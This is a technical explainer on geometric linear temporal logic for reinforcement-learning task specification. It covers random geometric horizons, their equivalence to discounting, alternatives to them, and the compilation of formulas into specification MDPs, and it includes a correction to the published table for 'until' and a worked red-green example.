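# Geometric linear temporal logic: task specifications with random-length horizons

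## Background: rewards, temporal logic and the 2017 proposal

Geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL) is a formal language for specifying tasks for reinforcement-learning agents. A designer writes a short formula, such as "not blue until red", and an algorithm turns it into rewards that the agent can learn from. Littman, Topcu and colleagues proposed the language in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) as an improvement on writing reward functions by hand. GLTL is a variant of linear temporal logic, which computer scientists have used since the 1970s to state how programs and other systems should behave over time.

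### Markov decision processes and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act by trial and error in an environment whose workings it does not know in advance. The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions. The simplest policies use only the current state, and more general ones use the whole history of states and actions. Many authors include the reward function in the MDP, but Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) define the objective separately in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. This separation is convenient for studying alternatives to the reward function.

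A reward function attaches a number to each state, or to each move between states. The agent's usual aim is to maximise the expected value of the discounted sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

A standard small example is the 4×3 grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which has three rows of four cells, with one cell blocked. As the online tutorial *MDP* describes it, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips sideways with probability 0.2, and an agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Entering the goal in the upper right corner gives a reward of +1, entering the bad cell just below it gives −1, and either event ends the run. Every other move gives −0.04. From the lower left corner, the agent can reach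 the goal in five moves by going up the left-hand column and along the top row. With γ = 0.9, a run in which every move goes as intended has a discounted sum of −0.04 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.6561, or about 0.52. The probability of such a run is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33 (own calculations). The value of the policy is the average of these sums over all possible runs.

Someone had to choose the −0.04, which, ignoring discounting, makes twenty-five wasted moves exactly as bad as one fall into the bad cell.

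### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) does without exchange rates. Its raw material is the atomic proposition, a basic yes-or-no fact about the current state, such as "at the goal". A labelling function maps each state of an environment to the set of atomic propositions that hold there. In the grid, the upper right cell gets the label *goal*, the cell below it gets the label *bad*, and the other cells get no label at all. As the agent moves about, its path becomes a sequence of labels, with reading 1 coming from the initial state. An LTL formula makes a true-or-false statement about an infinite sequence of this kind. (For the grid, treat the two end cells as places the agent never leaves, and the sequence goes on forever.)

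Formulas combine atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and four temporal operators:

| Operator | Symbol | True at the current reading when |
|---|---|---|
| next | ○p (or X p) | p holds at the following reading |
| eventually | ◇p (or F p) | p holds now or at some later reading |
| always | □p (or G p) | p holds now and at every later reading |
| until | p U q | q holds now or at some later reading, and p holds at every reading before that one |

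A sequence satisfies p U q ("p until q") if there is a reading j ≥ 1 such that q holds from reading j and p holds from every reading i with 1 ≤ i < j. The formula is therefore false if q never holds, even if p always holds. If q already holds from reading 1, p need not hold at all. The other two long-range operators are abbreviations built from "until", where ◇p means "true until p" and □p means "not eventually not p". The operands can themselves be temporal formulas, so the operators can be nested.

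Once the environment, the labelling function and the policy are fixed, the label sequence is random and a formula comes out true with some probability, the satisfaction probability. In symbols, for a policy π and a formula φ,

Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[1 if the label sequence satisfies φ, 0 otherwise].

The usual LTL objective is still, in 2026, to find the policy that maximises this satisfaction probability. *SpecRLBench* (2026) and *PlatoLTL* (2026) both define the probability in the same way, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) aims to maximise it in an unknown MDP.

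In the grid, the task "reach the goal without touching the bad cell" is written ¬bad U goal. An agent on the top row can slip into the cell that has the blocked cell on its left and the bad cell on its right. There it can keep pushing left against the block, which leaves it in place eight times in ten, sometimes slides it up or down, and never slides it right. A policy that does this, and otherwise keeps to the left-hand route, satisfies the formula with probability 1 (own calculation). With the rewards given earlier and γ = 0.9, the best action in the same cell is to move up, despite a one-in-ten risk of sliding into the bad cell, because waiting lowers the expected return (own calculation). Each policy is optimal for its own objective. The formula sets no time limit, so an agent that maximises the probability of satisfying it will wait as long as necessary.

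Another difference from ordinary rewards, which Yang and colleagues point out, is that the best policy for an LTL objective depends in general on history, whereas the best policy for a discounted reward needs only the current state. Suppose the task is to visit a red cell and then a green one. At a junction between them, the right move depends on whether the agent has already visited the red cell, which can't be determined from its position alone. So an agent with an LTL task needs some memory, and someone has to work out what it should remember.

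### Five task patterns

To show that LTL suits reinforcement learning, Littman and colleagues write five familiar benchmark tasks in it:

| Pattern | Formula | Benchmark | Meaning of the propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | ◇p | mountain car | p: at the top of the hill |
| Avoid | □¬q | cart-pole | q: the pole has dropped |
| Do in sequence | ◇(p ∧ ◇q) | taxi | p: passenger picked up; q: passenger delivered |
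| Stabilise | ◇□p | pendulum swing-up | p: the pendulum is upright |
| Reach while avoiding | ¬q U p | 4×3 grid | p: at the goal; q: in the bad cell |

These formulas look very natural and are worth comparing with the rewards people normally use. Gymnasium, a widely used software library maintained by the non-profit Farama Foundation, includes the first four tasks.

In mountain car, a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* gives a reward of −1 on every step, so the agent gets a higher total reward by arriving sooner. The formula ◇p is true whether the car arrives after a hundred steps or a million.

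In cart-pole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced by moving left and right. The reward in Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* is +1 for every step, and the run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. An agent that lasts 400 steps therefore scores more than one that lasts ten, although both fail □¬q equally. Littman and colleagues mention only the falling pole, so a designer who wants q to cover the straying cart as well has to build that into the labelling function.

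The taxi task is to fetch a passenger and deliver them to one of four places on a 5×5 grid. Farama Foundation's *Taxi* gives a reward of +20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off, and −1 for any other step. The formula makes the order of events explicit but does not include illegal attempts. This task needs no extra memory because the state already includes the passenger's location, and "in the taxi" is one of its five possible values.

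The pendulum starts at a random angle, and the agent applies torque to swing it upright and hold it there. The usual reward, from the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, is minus the sum of the squared angle, 0.1 times the squared angular velocity and 0.001 times the squared torque. Replacing this reward with ◇□p is appealing because nobody has to choose the weights, but the designer must then decide how close to vertical counts as upright.

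LTL formulas are shorter and easier to read than reward functions, partly because they leave things out. A reward function can account for speed, economy and partial success all at once, while an LTL formula states a requirement that a run either meets or fails. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) argues that this true-or-false semantics also leads to sparse rewards, because the agent often gets feedback only when it has satisfied the whole formula.

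One advantage of LTL is that its formulas can be combined. Littman and colleagues list two further patterns, progress (□◇g, "g happens again and again") and response (□(b → ◇g), "whenever b happens, g follows"), and note that a designer can combine such patterns to specify patrol routes with forbidden areas. The order of the operators matters. If p means that a pendulum is at the top, □◇p is true when it swings through the top forever, while ◇□p requires it to eventually stay there.

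### The thesis and the program analogy

The 2017 paper argues that rewards are an excellent way to control an agent's behaviour, but are hard to use for specifying behaviour in a way that does not depend on the environment. It concludes that designers need an intermediate language between the behaviour they have in mind and the reward function.

Littman and colleagues need to assume only that agents learn well from rewards once somebody has found the right ones. Few people in the field would object to this. Many hold a stronger view, Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) set out to specify exactly which conditions goals must meet for that hypothesis to hold.

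The 2017 paper argues that rewards work best when every outcome can be measured in one unit, such as money, time or energy. It is hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A designer's guess may stop working when the environment changes. The designer must then adjust the numbers and retrain the agent in the target environment, which undermines the purpose of autonomous learning. The paper also gives a small example in which no penalty on the bad states produces the desired behaviour. Littman repeated the complaint in a 2022 talk, *Programming Agents via Evaluative Feedback*, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives the difficulty of expressing such behaviours as rewards as a reason for working with LTL.

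An analogy with programming explains the term "environment-independent". The reward function is the program, the MDP is its input, the policy is its output, and reinforcement learning is the process of running it. A good program works on every input. A sorting routine, for example, should not need new constants for each list. On this view, a reward function that needs retuning for each environment is a badly written program.

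A formula looks like a better program because it refers only to atomic propositions, not to the states of a particular MDP. The same formula ¬q U p can be used in a grid, a warehouse or a kitchen. But each environment needs a labelling function, and the analogy doesn't settle whether that function belongs to the program or to the input. If designers have to write a new labelling function for every environment, the formula saves them only part of the work.

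### Earlier work and what GLTL changes

The idea of compiling temporal logic into rewards was two decades old by 2017, and Littman and colleagues credit it to *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996). An ordinary reward depends only on the current state, but people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee, but only after a request. *Rewarding Behaviors* lets the designer attach rewards to formulas in a logic of the past, such as "there was a request, and now there is coffee". Its algorithm then splits each state into copies that differ in the relevant history, such as "coffee requested" and "coffee not requested". The result is an ordinary MDP with an ordinary reward function, which standard methods can solve.

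That machinery already supplies the memory that temporal tasks need, and it can also handle deadlines. A follow-up paper, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), discusses rewarding a delivery within five steps of an order. But a fixed deadline requires tracking how long ago the order came in, and the designer still has to decide how much reward to attach to each formula.

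GLTL keeps "eventually", "always" and "until" (it has no "next"), but gives each a random horizon, whereas in LTL they apply forever. On every step the operator expires with the same probability μ, so the number of steps it lasts follows a geometric distribution. "Eventually p" now means that p happens before the operator expires, and "always p" means that p holds until it does. The agent maximises the probability that the formula is true, where both the horizons and the environment are random. Since the chance of expiry never changes, the agent does not have to count steps. The main motive is learning, because no finite number of trials can distinguish a transition that never fails from one that fails extremely rarely, and the truth of an LTL formula can depend on that difference. The change also alters what the formulas mean. A pole that stays up for 10,000 steps now has a better chance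 of satisfying "always" than one that falls after ten, and pushing against the blocked cell in the grid now lowers the agent's chance of success, because its "until" may expire while it waits.

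## The random horizon and the three operators

Every temporal operator in GLTL comes with its own biased coin. After each reading, the coin ends the operator's horizon with probability μ, whatever the earlier flips and whatever the agent does. If K is the number of readings the operator covers, then

Pr(K = k) = μ(1 − μ)ᵏ⁻¹ for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The number of readings an operator covers, K, follows a geometric distribution. An operator covers reading k only if it has survived k − 1 flips, each of which ends it with probability μ, so Pr(K ≥ k) = (1 − μ)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities over all k gives the mean, 1/μ. With μ = 0.01, an operator lasts 100 readings on average.

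The distribution has no memory. For an operator that has already survived m flips, the chance of surviving another n is

(1 − μ)ᵐ⁺ⁿ / (1 − μ)ᵐ = (1 − μ)ⁿ,

which does not contain m. An operator that has run for 500 readings is exactly as likely to last another 100 as one that has just started. Among distributions on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, only the geometric has this property, and it is the reason for choosing it. The agent never gains anything by knowing how long an operator has been running, so the machine compiled from a formula needs extra states only for events, and "not simply the passage of time", as Littman and colleagues put it.

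### Two conventions for μ

The 2017 paper uses μ inconsistently. Its definitions draw the horizon from a geometric distribution "with parameter μ", which could mean either the chance of stopping or the chance of continuing. In the worked example that follows, μ = 0.9 is the chance of continuing, but in the tables for constructing the machine, μ is the chance of stopping. An "always" with parameter 0.9 lasts ten readings on average if μ is the chance of continuing, and 1.1 if it is the chance of stopping.

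Later work defines the parameter as the probability of expiry. Yang and colleagues read "eventually goal" with parameter 0.1 as reaching the goal within H steps, where H is geometric with success parameter 0.1. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), which gives the most careful definition of GLTL's semantics, writes θ for the parameter and defines it as the probability that an "expiration event" occurs on a given step. However, its example formula has 0.9 on both operators, which would make them last barely more than one reading and may be left over from the other convention. From here on, μ is the chance of expiry, so the 0.9 of the 2017 example becomes 0.1.

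### Eventually, always and until

GLTL writes the parameter as a subscript on the operator. For atomic propositions p and q, the three operators mean the following.

| Operator | True when | Probability of being true, for a given run |
|---|---|---|
| ◇_μ p | p holds at some reading from 1 to K | (1 − μ)ᵀ⁻¹, where T is the first reading at which p holds |
| □_μ q | q holds at every reading from 1 to K | 1 − (1 − μ)ᵀ⁻¹, where T is the first reading at which q fails |
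| q U_μ p | p holds at some reading from 1 to K, and q holds at every reading before that | (1 − μ)ᵀ⁻¹ if q does not fail before reading T, otherwise 0, where T is the first reading at which p holds |

The right-hand column follows from the coin flips. "Eventually p" is true if the operator is still running at reading T, which requires it to last through T − 1 flips. "Always q" is false exactly when the operator is still running when q first fails, which is why its entry has a "one minus". If the event never happens, T is infinite and the power is zero.

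The 2017 tables and *Computably Continuous* handle ties the same way. The operator processes each label before the coin flip that can end its horizon, so an arrival or a violation at the last reading still counts. In an "until", q may also fail at the same reading at which p arrives.

Since the environment is random too, T varies from run to run. The value of a policy is therefore an expectation, E[(1 − μ)ᵀ⁻¹] for "eventually" and 1 − E[(1 − μ)ᵀ⁻¹] for "always".

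In mountain car with μ = 0.01, a car that reaches the flag after 100 steps, at reading 101, satisfies ◇_μ p with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If it takes 200 steps, the probability is about 0.13.

The expectation is over the power, not over T itself, so policies with the same mean arrival time can score differently. A policy that always arrives at reading 101 scores 0.37, while one that arrives at reading 2 in half of its runs and at reading 200 in the other half scores 0.56. Even a policy that arrives at reading 2 half the time and otherwise never arrives scores 0.495, more than the one that always arrives (own calculations). An LTL objective would reverse that ranking, giving 1 to the policy that always arrives and 0.5 to the one that arrives half the time. The preference for gambling on an early arrival weakens as μ shrinks, but at any fixed μ such a gamble scores higher than a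 certain arrival at the same mean time.

In cart-pole, an agent that lasts ten steps and one that lasts 400 both fail □¬q. The geometric "always" operator, □_μ, distinguishes them. With μ = 0.01, a pole that stays up for ten readings and drops at the eleventh satisfies □_μ ¬q with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.10. The probability is about 0.98 for a pole that stays up for 400 readings and 1 for one that never drops (own calculations).

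Now suppose that the pole starts upright and has a small chance ε of dropping on every step. At each good reading the operator either expires, which means success, or carries on, in which case the pole has to survive the next step. The value V therefore satisfies V = μ + (1 − μ)(1 − ε)V, and so

V = μ / (μ + ε − με).

With μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.0011 this is about 0.90. A controller that drops the pole at reading 1 in a tenth of its runs and never drops it in the others also gets 0.90. After 1,000 readings the first controller still has the pole up in about a third of its runs, and the second in nine tenths (own calculations). The value of "always" averages the chance of survival over all possible horizons, with more weight on the short ones, so it doesn't show how safe the system is at any particular time. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about their safety constraint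 in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the constraint as geometrically averaged survival and distinguish it from hard safety at every point in time. In their framework violations also shorten the horizon, whereas in GLTL nothing the agent does affects K.

The task ¬bad U_μ goal on the 4×3 grid illustrates "until". An agent that starts in the lower left corner and makes five successful moves is at the goal at reading 6, so with μ = 0.01 it succeeds with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Moves often slip, so the best policy's overall probability of success is about 0.93, whereas a policy could satisfy the LTL version of the task with probability 1.

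The more interesting cell is the one between the block and the bad cell, where the best policy in LTL is to push against the block and wait for a slip. Solving the equations for the whole grid gives these values for an agent that starts in that cell (own calculations):

| Expiry probability | Mean horizon | Push against the block | Move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.804 | 0.834 |

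The agent should still wait at μ = 0.01, but at μ = 0.02 it should accept the one-in-ten risk of sliding into the bad cell, because the "until" is too likely to expire while it waits. The switch comes at μ ≈ 0.0155, a mean horizon of about 65 readings. So the formula still trades time against danger, much as the −0.04 per move did in the reward function, and the designer sets that trade-off by choosing μ.

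### A geometric horizon is a discount factor

The expression (1 − μ)ᵀ⁻¹ is the discounted value of a single reward of 1 received at reading T, with discount factor γ = 1 − μ.

The general result is old. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, credit it to Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes, point to Martin Puterman's textbook as well, and give a short proof. Suppose that an agent collects undiscounted rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on until a geometric horizon K ends the run. It receives the reward rₙ only if K ≥ n, which has probability (1 − μ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected total is therefore

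E[r₁ + (1 − μ)r₂ + (1 − μ)²r₃ + …],

which is the ordinary discounted objective. A discount factor of 0.99 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of stopping after every step are two descriptions of the same problem. (Ribera Borrell and colleagues count from zero, so their horizon is one less than K.)

The argument requires the horizon to be independent of the states and actions, as GLTL's coin flips are. The equivalence holds only in expectation, as Ribera Borrell and colleagues point out. With a reward of 1 on every step and μ = 0.01, the discounted sum of an endless run is always exactly 100. The undiscounted sum up to a random horizon also averages 100, but in any one run it equals K, which may be 3 or 400. This variation doesn't affect an agent that maximises an average, but anyone who watches a single run or estimates the value from a few simulated ones will notice it.

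GLTL is somewhat more general than ordinary discounting because each operator has its own coin, so a formula with several operators can give them different values of μ. Other logics discount time without coins. Littman and colleagues cite 2014 work by Almagor, Boker and Kupferman in which "eventually" has a satisfaction value that shrinks the longer fulfilment takes. These values can equal GLTL's, but they are degrees of satisfaction, while GLTL's are probabilities that a true-or-false statement is true.

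Whether the preference for speed is welcome depends on what the designer wants. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats it as a bias to be kept small. If every episode has the same fixed length and the reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every policy's score by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. If an episode stops as soon as the task succeeds or fails, the discounted score favours earlier success even when the plain probability of success is the same. For episodes of at most H steps, the paper shows that γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H) is enough to keep the bias below ξ. With H = 100 and ξ = 0.05, this gives a γ of about 0.9995, or in GLTL's terms a mean horizon of nearly 2,000 steps, about twenty times the longest episode (own calculation). A designer who wants the LTL probability needs a horizon on that scale. A designer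 who means "within about 100 steps" would choose μ = 0.01, but the resulting horizon only averages 100 steps and varies widely around that.

### How vague "about 100 steps" is

The standard deviation of the geometric distribution is √(1 − μ)/μ, which is almost as large as the mean for small μ. At μ = 0.01, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 99.5. About 10% of horizons last 10 steps or fewer, and about 10% last more than 230. Half end by step 69, and the most likely length is one step (own calculations).

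The mean and shape of the horizon's distribution can't be adjusted separately, because the single parameter μ fixes both. *Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time* points out that discount factors in general assume a particular shape for the distribution of stopping times, which a modeller who knows only the average duration has little reason to assume.

The obvious alternative is a fixed deadline, such as "reach the goal within 100 steps". Its meaning is precise, but the agent has to know how much time is left. In the cell next to the block, an agent with 90 moves left should push against the block, as in LTL. With exactly two moves left, pushing succeeds with probability only 0.08, because the agent must slip upward on the first move and then move right, whereas moving up and then right succeeds with probability 0.64 (own calculations). The best action changes as the deadline approaches,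 so the state has to include the step count, and the grid's nine non-terminal cells become 900 states.

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Discount Factors and Random Horizon* (Ilhuicatzi-Roldán, Cruz-Suárez and Chávez-Rodríguez, 2017) puts both cases into one framework. Any random horizon that is independent of the process acts as a sequence of discount factors, one per step, each equal to the probability of surviving that step given survival so far. For a geometric horizon, the factors are all 1 − μ. For a fixed deadline, they are 1 until the deadline and then 0. When the horizon has a known maximum, the paper's optimal policy has one rule for each time step.

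A compromise is to run several geometric stages in a row. Each stage starts when the previous one expires, and the horizon ends when the last one does. Ten stages that each expire with probability 0.1 at each step last 10 steps each on average, so the mean is still 100. Because the stages are independent, their variances add up to 10 × 0.9/0.1² = 900, and the standard deviation drops to 30. The table compares the three options (own calculations).

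| | One stage, μ = 0.01 | Ten stages, μ = 0.1 each | Fixed deadline of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 99.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Shortest tenth of horizons | up to 10 | up to 64 | 100 |
| Longest tenth of horizons | over 230 | over 140 | 100 |
| Value of "eventually p" if p first holds at reading 51 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Value if p first holds at reading 151 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Copies of each environment state | 1 | 10 | 100 |

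With a mean of 100 steps, a chain of ten stages already behaves quite like a deadline and needs a tenth of the memory of a step counter. The agent has to know which stage it is in, but within a stage the coin is still memoryless. A chain of n equal stages with mean m has a standard deviation of m√(1/n − 1/m), so halving or doubling n changes it only by a factor of about √2 while n is small. Reducing the standard deviation from 30 steps to 10 means going from 10 stages to 50. With 100 stages, each stage lasts exactly one step and the chain is a step counter (own calculations).

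Queueing theorists have studied such chains for decades as phase-type distributions. *Approximating non-Markovian Behaviour by Markovian Models* (Horváth, 2003) notes that discrete-time versions can represent a fixed duration exactly, and that their smallest achievable spread depends on both the number of stages and the mean. In continuous time, the smallest spread depends only on the number of stages, and a chain of equal stages achieves it. *Phase-Type Distributions and Majorization* (O'Cinneide, 1991) attributes this last result to Aldous and Shepp and strengthens it. GLTL as published gives each operator a single stage. Adding more would be a small change to the compiled machine, and seems well worth making for tasks where a horizon of three steps would make no sense.

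Designers who need exact deadlines can instead use timed reward machines, which Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduce in *About Time*. These are small automata that output rewards and have clocks. A transition can depend on a clock's value. In their version of the taxi task, for example, the taxi has to pick up the passenger while clock y is at most 14, and a second clock makes it drive slowly. The agent may also choose to wait before acting.

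The clocks enlarge the state space, which GLTL set out to avoid. When time runs in whole steps, the learning algorithm adds the reading of every clock to the state. Each clock can take any value from 0 to the largest constant in the conditions, plus one value for "later than that". Two clocks and a largest constant of 14 multiply the number of states by 16², or 256 (own calculation). The designer also has to go back to choosing numerical rewards and costs. Roy and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives finer control than a specification that only accepts or rejects. They also cite earlier work that keeps to logic by translating formulas of metric temporal logic, whose operators carry explicit time bounds, into timed automata that give a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.

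## Compiling a formula into a specification MDP

A task with one temporal operator amounts to a discounted reward, but most tasks have several operators, each with its own coin, and the agent has to remember which parts it has completed. Littman and colleagues handle both problems by compiling the formula into a specification MDP, a small machine that reads one label per step, moves between states, and ends in *accept* if the formula is true or *reject* if it is false. The name "MDP" is slightly misleading because the agent makes no choices inside the machine. Its "actions" stand for conditions on the label, such as "red holds". From each state, the label and the coins alone determine the next one.

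The compiler works recursively, building a small machine for each atomic proposition and combining these machines from the inside of the formula outwards. Without brackets, "not" binds most tightly, then the temporal operators, then "and", then "or". Operators of equal rank group from the right, so □_μ ◇_μ p means □_μ(◇_μ p). Brackets matter in sequence tasks because ◇_μ red ∧ ◇_μ green requires both colours in any order, while ◇_μ(red ∧ ◇_μ green) requires red and then green.

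### Atomic propositions and Boolean operators

The specification MDP for an atomic proposition p has three states: initial, accept and reject. It reads one label, then moves to accept if p holds and to reject if it doesn't. It has no random expiration because p contains no temporal operator.

For ¬φ, the compiler takes the machine for φ and swaps accept and reject.

For φ₁ ∧ φ₂, the construction runs the two machines side by side on the same labels, so each state of the new machine is a pair of states, one from each machine. The new machine rejects as soon as either machine rejects, and accepts once both have accepted. The two machines make their random transitions independently, so the probability of a joint transition is the product of the separate probabilities. When several joint transitions lead to the same state (usually reject), their probabilities are added.

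The two machines often finish at different times. In red ∧ ◇_μ green, the machine for "red" finishes after reading one label, while the machine for "eventually green" may read hundreds. The 2017 rules keep pairs in which one machine has accepted and the other is still running, but they do not define the accepted machine's next transition. It has to stay in its accept state, and the simplest way to ensure this is to give every accept state a self-loop with probability 1 on every label. If the "red" machine restarted instead, the agent would have to stay on red until it reached green.

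Disjunction needs no separate rule, because φ₁ ∨ φ₂ is equivalent to ¬(¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂). Swapping accept and reject for each negation gives a product machine that accepts as soon as either side accepts and rejects only when both have rejected. If one side rejects first, it must stay in its rejecting state while the other runs.

### Where the coins enter

The machine for a temporal operator adds its own coin flip to the machine for its operand. After each label, the inner machine moves first and has then accepted, rejected or not yet finished. If that result does not decide the operator's outcome, the operator's machine flips its coin. The rules for "eventually" and "always" are as follows.

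| Inner machine for φ | ◇_μ φ | □_μ φ |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | accept: 1 | restart φ: 1 − μ; accept: μ |
| rejects | restart φ: 1 − μ; reject: μ | reject: 1 |
| still running | continue φ: 1 − μ; reject: μ | continue φ: 1 − μ; accept: μ |

"Restart" means the inner machine returns to its initial state and reads the next label from there. "Eventually" restarts it after a failure because φ only has to succeed once, while "always" restarts it after a success because φ has to succeed every time.

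If the coin makes "eventually" expire, the formula is false because the agent has run out of time, but if it makes "always" expire, the formula is true because the agent has kept the condition for as long as it had to. In cart-pole, □_μ ¬q compiles to a machine with one running state (a state that is neither accept nor reject). At μ = 0.01, each reading with the pole up leads back to that state with probability 0.99 and to accept with probability 0.01, and a dropped pole leads to reject. The corresponding LTL machine has the same loop but no route to accept, since no finite number of good readings proves that a pole will stay up forever.

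*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* expresses the same idea without machines. It adds an artificial proposition e, which comes true with probability μ at each reading and marks the operator's expiry, and rewrites the formula in ordinary LTL. For atomic p and q, "eventually p" becomes ¬e U p, so p must come true with no expiry at an earlier reading. "Always q" becomes q U (q ∧ e), where expiry completes the task.

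"Until" has more cases because it has two operands. In φ₁ U_μ φ₂, φ₁ is the condition to maintain and φ₂ is the condition to achieve.

| Machine for φ₁ | Machine for φ₂ | Next state of φ₁ U_μ φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| any result | accepts | accept: 1 |
| rejects | rejects or still running | reject: 1 |
| accepts | rejects | restart both: 1 − μ; reject: μ (corrected) |
| accepts | still running | restart φ₁, continue φ₂: 1 − μ; reject: μ |
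| still running | rejects | continue φ₁, restart φ₂: 1 − μ; reject: μ |
| still running | still running | continue both: 1 − μ; reject: μ |

In the table, the operator accepts if φ₂ has accepted. Otherwise, it rejects if φ₁ has rejected. If neither has happened, the coin flip determines whether the operator expires. If it expires, it rejects, as "eventually" does. Otherwise, it restarts any operand that has finished and leaves the others running.

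When the operands are random, the probabilities in these tables multiply those of the inner moves. For example, if an inner machine continues with probability 0.99 and the operator around it continues with probability 0.99, the combined machine continues with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

### An error in the table for "until"

The row marked "corrected" differs from the 2017 paper. In that paper, if φ₁ accepts and φ₂ rejects, the machine goes with probability 1 − μ to the pair (φ₁ accepted, φ₂ rejected). That state does not exist, because the construction has already removed every pair in which either operand has finished. The corrected row uses the pair of initial states instead, which is consistent with the rest of the construction.

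Three things support this interpretation. First, the neighbouring rows restart whichever operand has finished, so when both have finished, both should restart. Second, the paper defines "eventually φ" as "true until φ". Because "true" accepts at every reading, a rejection by φ always falls under the faulty row, whereas the paper's separate table for "eventually" correctly returns to the initial state. Third, the correction reproduces the success probability for "until" in the previous section's table of operators.

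The faulty row affects ordinary tasks. In ¬blue U_μ red, "not blue" accepts and "red" rejects whenever the agent is on a plain cell, so the machine uses this row on every uneventful step. A programmer who followed the printed row would probably notice the error at once, because the program would look for a missing state. Someone who kept the missing state and let finished operands stay finished would get a worse result, because the machine would wait in that state until it expired and rejected. The "until" could then succeed only if the agent started on red.

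The other rows are correct. Swapping accept and reject in both the inner machine and the new machine turns the table for "eventually" into the table for "always", as the identity □_μ φ = ¬◇_μ ¬φ requires. The notation can confuse an implementer, though, because the paper uses the same symbols for the accept and reject states of both machines. In the table for "eventually", for example, when the inner machine moves to its "rej₂", the new machine moves to its own "rej₂" only with probability μ.

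The published construction has no rule for "next", so a designer has no direct way to require that something happen exactly one step later. A rule would be easy to add, since the machine for "next φ" would only need one extra state to ignore one label before starting the machine for φ. *Computably Continuous* includes "next" as an operator without a coin. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to translate English commands for robots into GLTL. Their grammar also includes "next", but none of the commands they collected needed it.

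### The red-green task in full

The main example in the 2017 paper is

(¬blue U_μ red) ∧ ◇_μ(red ∧ ◇_μ green),

or "avoid blue until red, and eventually red and then eventually green". It has three temporal operators and so three coins. Below, all three have μ = 0.01, and the probabilities are own calculations from the corrected rules.

The first step is to compile ¬blue U_μ red. Both operands finish after a single reading, so the machine has one running state. It accepts on red and rejects on blue without red. On any other label, it stays in that state with probability 0.99 and rejects with probability 0.01.

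**Step 2** builds the machine for ◇_μ green, which also has one running state. It accepts if green holds. Otherwise, it stays in that state with probability 0.99 and rejects with probability 0.01.

**Step 3: red ∧ ◇_μ green.** At its initial state, this machine rejects unless the label includes red. If the label includes both colours, it accepts. If the label includes red but not green, the red side moves to accept and stays there, while the green side keeps running with probability 0.99, which puts the machine in a second running state where only green is still needed. From there the machine behaves like the one in step 2.

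**Step 4: ◇_μ(red ∧ ◇_μ green).** The outer "eventually" can also expire, but while it survives, the machine can restart. Suppose the machine is in its initial state and reads red without green. With probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, both operators survive and the machine moves on to check for green. With probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, the inner "eventually" expires and the outer one survives, so the machine restarts and must read red again. With probability 0.01, the outer operator expires and the machine rejects, whether or not the inner one also expires.

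**Step 5: the conjunction.** The last step runs the machines from steps 1 and 4 side by side. Of the possible pairs, the machine can reach only three running states:

- *Before red*: the agent has not reached red and must avoid blue.
- *Red seen*: the "until" has accepted, and the agent needs green.
- *Red needed again*: the "until" has accepted, but the inner "eventually" has expired, so the agent has to return to red before green will count.

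Together with accept and reject, that makes five states. The following table gives all their transitions.

| Current state | Label | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before red | red and green | accept: 1 |
| Before red | red, not green | red seen: 0.9801; red needed again: 0.0099; reject: 0.01 |
| Before red | blue, not red | reject: 1 |
| Before red | neither red nor blue | before red: 0.9801; reject: 0.0199 |
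| Red seen | green | accept: 1 |
| Red seen | not green | red seen: 0.9801; red needed again: 0.0099; reject: 0.01 |
| Red needed again | red and green | accept: 1 |
| Red needed again | red, not green | red seen: 0.9801; red needed again: 0.0099; reject: 0.01 |
| Red needed again | not red | red needed again: 0.99; reject: 0.01 |

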